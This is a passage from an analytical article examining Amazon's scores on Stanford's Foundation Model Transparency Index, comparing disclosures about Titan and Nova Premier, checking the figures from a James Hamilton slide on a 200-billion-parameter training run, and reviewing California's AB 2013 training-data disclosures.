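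Documents published in between probably account for most of Amazon's 25-point rise, and the new method for several points. The method probably added fewer than 13 points, which would be about half the rise. Some of AI21's 13 points may also have come from new documents, and Amazon had much more to publish because it had taken its model from private preview to general release. An exact split would require repeating the October search on what was public in February 2024.

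Points due to the method still have some value to readers. The researchers wondered whether information counts as transparent if a systematic search can't find it. Gathering scattered statements in one report makes them easier to find, even when the report adds nothing new.

### Did the index make Amazon more open?

Bommasani and colleagues think the index probably contributes to greater transparency. They expect it to attract attention from customers, investors and the press, give companies concrete targets, and help employees who already favor disclosure. But they concede that it is hard to establish why a company changes its practices, because companies seldom explain.

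Their template for testing this was a pair of audits of face recognition software. Companies that the first audit named reduced their systems' racial and gender disparities within a year, while two companies that only the second audit examined, one of them Amazon, still had large ones. The same comparison gives little evidence that the index had an effect, since the eight companies it had scored before averaged only about one point more than the six newcomers. It could still have had one, because the newcomers could study the October indicators too. Three of the six newcomers had also released their models' weights, compared with three of the eight, and models with open weights tend to score higher.

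There are good reasons to doubt that the index had much effect on Amazon. AWS (2022) launched its Service Cards on November 30, 2022, almost eleven months before the first index, with cards for face matching, identity documents and speech transcription. It could well have written one for Titan without Stanford's prompting. Competition may also have been a motive. Svetlana Sicular, a Gartner analyst, told VentureBeat that the cards were a sign of Amazon trying to catch up with competitors such as Microsoft and Google on responsible AI. Amazon had also promised in April 2023 to release Titan more widely, and much of the documentation would have come with that release anyway.

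The index's influence should be most direct in the new disclosures, and Amazon made five. These count in the index's favor, as does Amazon's participation. Cohere and Inflection, which had both scored higher than Amazon in October, declined to take part. Publicly ranking last may have given Amazon a reason to participate, but some companies told the researchers they did so because customers had asked about transparency, and Amazon could have been one of them. The index may also have influenced what AWS put in the Titan card, but no direct evidence of this has emerged.

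Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) raised a more basic objection in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, which called for more precision in evaluating transparency. Introducing the critique, Lambert complained that the index defined transparency in a way that suits technology companies. Amazon's results lend this some support. Of its 29 additional points, 26 were for the model and its use, where disclosure helps to sell the product, and none were for data or computing power. But the index's researchers made this imbalance easy to see by publishing scores for each subject alongside the total.

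## What is known about Titan's training, and what Amazon later disclosed about Nova

Amazon told the index's researchers that it trained Titan on data from licensed, open-source and publicly available sources, which it reviewed for bias, toxicity and legal issues. This description names no datasets and gives no amounts, so a reader can't tell whether the model learned mostly from news, code or shopping pages. The index scores such details separately, and Titan Text Express received no points on any of the ten data indicators because Amazon's answer was so general.

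More specific figures about Amazon's training do exist. The difficulty is working out which model they belong to.

### A training run without a name

In January 2024, James Hamilton, a senior vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon, gave a talk called *Constraint-Driven Innovation* (Hamilton, 2024). He described an Amazon training run in far more detail than Amazon gave the index about Express. The program of CIDR (2024), a database research conference, lists the talk as the opening keynote, and most of it was about databases.

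One slide described training a model with 200 billion parameters, or weights. The model was dense, so it used all its parameters for every token. Amazon trained it on 4 trillion tokens in 48 days, including time lost to faulty machines, using 1,720 servers with eight Nvidia A100 chips each. Hamilton put the cost at about $65 million and the electricity used at 11.9 gigawatt-hours.

A model of this size doesn't fit on one chip, and Hamilton outlined how Amazon divided the work. The eight chips in each server shared the arithmetic within each part of the model. Forty servers formed a pipeline, each handling one section of the model and passing its results to the next. Amazon ran 43 of these pipelines side by side on different text, using all 1,720 servers. Each training step used about 4 million tokens, so the whole run took about a million steps, or one every four seconds.

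The other figures also fit together. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

6 × 200 billion × 4 trillion = 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations

The training compute works out to 84 trillion operations per second for each of the 13,760 chips over 48 days, or 27% of Nvidia's 312 trillion rating for the A100 on this kind of work. That rate is believable for a long run with interruptions. The power draw was 10.3 megawatts, which over 1,152 hours does come to 11.9 GWh. Writer, the much smaller company that reported its electricity use to the index, used about a fifteenth as much.

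Hamilton seems to have calculated the $65 million cost by simply multiplying the chip-hours by Amazon's public price. The run took 15.9 million chip-hours, which works out to about $4.10 per chip-hour. Amazon rents out the same type of server, the P4d, which has eight chips. Millman's *AWS launches next-gen GPU instances for machine learning* gave its launch price as $32.77 an hour, which is also about $4.10 per chip.

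If so, $65 million is what a customer would have paid at the full rate, and the run probably cost Amazon much less. The bill would have been about $23 million at $11.57 an hour, the price Millman gave for customers who reserved servers for three years. The check requires the old prices, because AWS (2025) cut the full rate for these servers by 33% in June 2025. At the reduced rate, the run would cost about $43 million.

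### Was it Titan?

Hamilton did not name the model. The slide dates the run to "earlier this year", but a 48-day run can't have fitted into the first two weeks of January 2024, so Hamilton probably wrote the slide in 2023 and reused it. The run would then have taken place in the year Amazon previewed Titan and then released Express and Lite, which is the best reason to think it produced a Titan model.

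Nvidia, which made the chips, also provided some support for this account. In November 2023, it described how a team at AWS had spent several months training Titan models with NeMo, Nvidia's software for building language models. Leonard Lausen, a senior applied scientist at AWS, said NeMo let the team scale up to larger clusters while keeping the chips busy. AWS had added its own method of streaming training data from its storage service to the chips. AWS's network could link more than 10,000 chips directly, and NeMo spread the model across many chips instead of only running copies of it on different text. Hamilton's run fits this description, but almost any attempt to train a 200-billion-parameter model on Nvidia chips in 2023 would too.

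Several outside sources repeat the figures, but their sourcing doesn't settle the question. In March 2024, *Import AI 365* (Clark, 2024), a newsletter about AI research, reported the run as Amazon's and didn't mention Titan. *Amazon Titan TG-1* (Thompson, 2023), a web page with later updates, then listed Titan as a 200-billion-parameter model, citing only Clark. It also attached the figures to a particular model, the preview version that AWS had renamed Express, although nothing in the newsletter or the slide supports that choice.

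The research group Epoch AI includes "Amazon Titan" in a table of large training runs, with 13,760 chips and 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. These figures match Hamilton's slide too closely to be an independent estimate. The table dates the model to September 28, 2023, when Titan's text model was still in private preview. All of this comes from one source, which doesn't mention Titan.

Reuters' *Amazon sets new team to trains ambitious AI model codenamed 'Olympus'* (2023), citing two anonymous people, reported that Amazon was also working on a model with 2 trillion parameters. Olympus was ten times the size of Hamilton's model, so the slide was probably not about it. Still, Titan was not the only candidate for the model on the slide, and large developers also train models that they never release.

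Titan's prices are another reason to doubt that a model sold as a bargain had 200 billion parameters. Running a dense model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a model of that size needs 4 × 10¹⁷ operations to process a million tokens. An A100 working at its full rated speed would take 21 minutes, which costs about 52 cents at the three-year rate, and chips run slower than that in practice. Wring lists Premier at 50 cents per million input tokens and Express at 20 cents, which would leave Amazon no profit on either. This is weak evidence, since other price lists put Express higher, Amazon pays less for its servers than it charges, and newer chips are more efficient.

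The run was probably part of the Titan program, since Titan was the model family Amazon was preparing to sell at the time. It is unknown whether the resulting model ever reached customers, and the figures can't be reliably attributed to Express or Premier.

### Why public facts earned no points

Express scored zero on the index's indicator for core frameworks, the main software a developer uses to build a model. Months earlier, Nvidia had named the software used for Titan models, but neither Nvidia nor Lausen specified which models they meant beyond "some of the largest", and Express may not have been among them.

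The index's researchers stated the same principle for hardware in their next edition. According to the scoring notes in Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, a company gets no point for disclosing the hardware it generally uses if it doesn't say what it used for the model in question. This rule is sensible because a customer who wants to estimate the carbon footprint of using Express can't do much with an energy figure that may belong to another model.

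Although Hamilton's slide isn't evidence about Express, it shows that Amazon tracked the tokens, chips, days and electricity used in a large training run, and that a senior engineer could present those figures in public. Publishing the same figures for the model it reported on in 2025 could have earned Amazon up to five points, for data size, computation, training time, hardware and energy. The gaps in Amazon's reports therefore probably reflect a decision not to publish rather than a lack of records.

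### What Amazon disclosed about Nova Premier

For the December 2025 index, Amazon reported on Nova Premier, from the family that replaced Titan. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that Amazon scored two points lower than in 2024, which puts it at 39. The average fell from 58 to about 41, so Amazon went from 17 points below average to about two points below. Amazon's decline was the smallest of the six that the researchers list, which include drops of 29 points for Meta and 37 for Mistral.

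The table compares what Amazon disclosed about how it built the two models.

| Subject | Titan Text Express, May 2024 | Nova Premier, December 2025 | Point for Nova Premier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Amazon obtained the data | General statement about sources | Licensing, web crawling, synthetic generation and human annotation | Yes |
| Names of the main public datasets | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No |
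| Amount of training data | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No |
| Who provided the computing power | Not credited | AWS | Yes |
| Chips | Not disclosed | Three types named for the Nova family, without numbers | No |
| Computation and training time | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No |
| Energy | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No |
| Number of parameters | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No |

Amazon now says it used its own Trainium1 chips and Nvidia's A100 and H100 for Nova. It also earned the point for naming the hardware's owner, an easy one that it had missed with Express. But it still did not disclose the quantities that matter most for judging a model's cost and environmental impact. When asked how much data it had used, Amazon gave the context lengths of four Nova models instead.

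Amazon described the sources of Nova's data in almost the same words it had used for Titan's, but earned a point by adding how it had acquired the data. It earned another point for listing three processing methods: filtering, deduplication and enrichment. It gave the same answer for the indicator on how it carries out those methods, and earned no point there.

Some of Amazon's more useful disclosures earned no points. Amazon mentioned a licensing agreement that lets it train its models on *New York Times* content, which is more concrete than anything in its statement about Titan's data. The researchers gave this a zero because Amazon didn't clarify whether it was the only source of licensed data. Amazon also said that it doesn't train AWS models on what business customers send through Bedrock, but that it may use conversations on its own website, nova.amazon.com, to develop AI models. The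 researchers gave this a zero too, because they couldn't tell whether that site was the only product supplying such data.

Amazon also published prompt templates for 12 of the 16 evaluations in Nova Premier's main results, which it had not done for Titan Text Premier. Stanford CRFM still gave Amazon a zero for reproducibility, partly because it hadn't released the code.

### Why the two totals are hard to compare

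Amazon's total score fell by two points, although its upstream score rose from 3 out of 32 for Express to 6 out of 34 for Nova Premier. The decline came from the other two domains, where its combined score fell from 38 out of 68 to 33 out of 66.

The researchers had rewritten the indicators, so the lower score does not show that Amazon had become more secretive about model basics. In 2024, Express earned five of the six points for model basics, and a company could earn separate points for stating what kinds of input and output its model handled. In 2025, one indicator covered inputs, outputs, size, components and architecture, and a company had to disclose all of them. Nova Premier scored zero on that indicator, although Amazon had listed its inputs and outputs.

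The researchers also changed the upstream indicators, replacing the old data and data labor categories with 20 indicators on how companies acquire and process data and what it contains. Nova Premier earned three of these points, including one for explaining that Amazon generates synthetic data to test the model against attacks. The researchers dropped the indicator for core frameworks, on which Express had scored zero, from the upstream list. They added indicators for the cost of building the model and how the company organizes its staff, and Amazon scored zero on both.

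The average is no better a basis for comparison. The 2025 edition scored 13 companies, including newcomers such as xAI, which tied for last place with 14 points. The researchers had to gather the information for six of the 13 themselves, and companies that write their own reports, as Amazon did, tend to score higher. This weaker field explains part of Amazon's apparent catch-up, but Amazon also made a real relative gain, since several established companies lost far more points than it did under the same new questions.

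A fair comparison would require rescoring Express under the 2025 rules. Amazon had become slightly more open on the upstream questions that stayed broadly the same, mainly by naming its computing provider.

### Disclosures under the law

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required companies to publish information about the data used to train generative AI systems offered to Californians. Tech Policy Press' *California Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes the law as covering both current and future systems. The law firm Goodwin (2026) counts 12 categories of required information and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted notices whose titles cite the law.

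AWS's undated *Generative AI Development Disclosure* is probably its response to AB 2013. It doesn't mention the law, but it covers several of the same subjects, such as synthetic data, personal information and when data collection began. Amazon has a disclosure on a separate help page with the same title and much of the same text.

AWS wrote a single notice for all its generative AI services, so it contains little about any one of them. Unlike the old Titan statement, it discloses that AWS's training data may include copyrighted or otherwise protected material and personal information, but it doesn't specify whether Titan's did. AWS gives the size of its datasets as "thousands to trillions of data points", a range that spans a factor of about a billion. The only Amazon model the notice names is Nova Premier, as an example of safety testing.

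No training-data notice specifically about Titan has been found. Amazon may not have needed one for Premier if it retired the model before the law took effect. By then, Amazon's voluntary reporting had already shifted to its Nova models, which are the focus of its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published in November 2025 under a scheme the G7 countries set up for AI developers.
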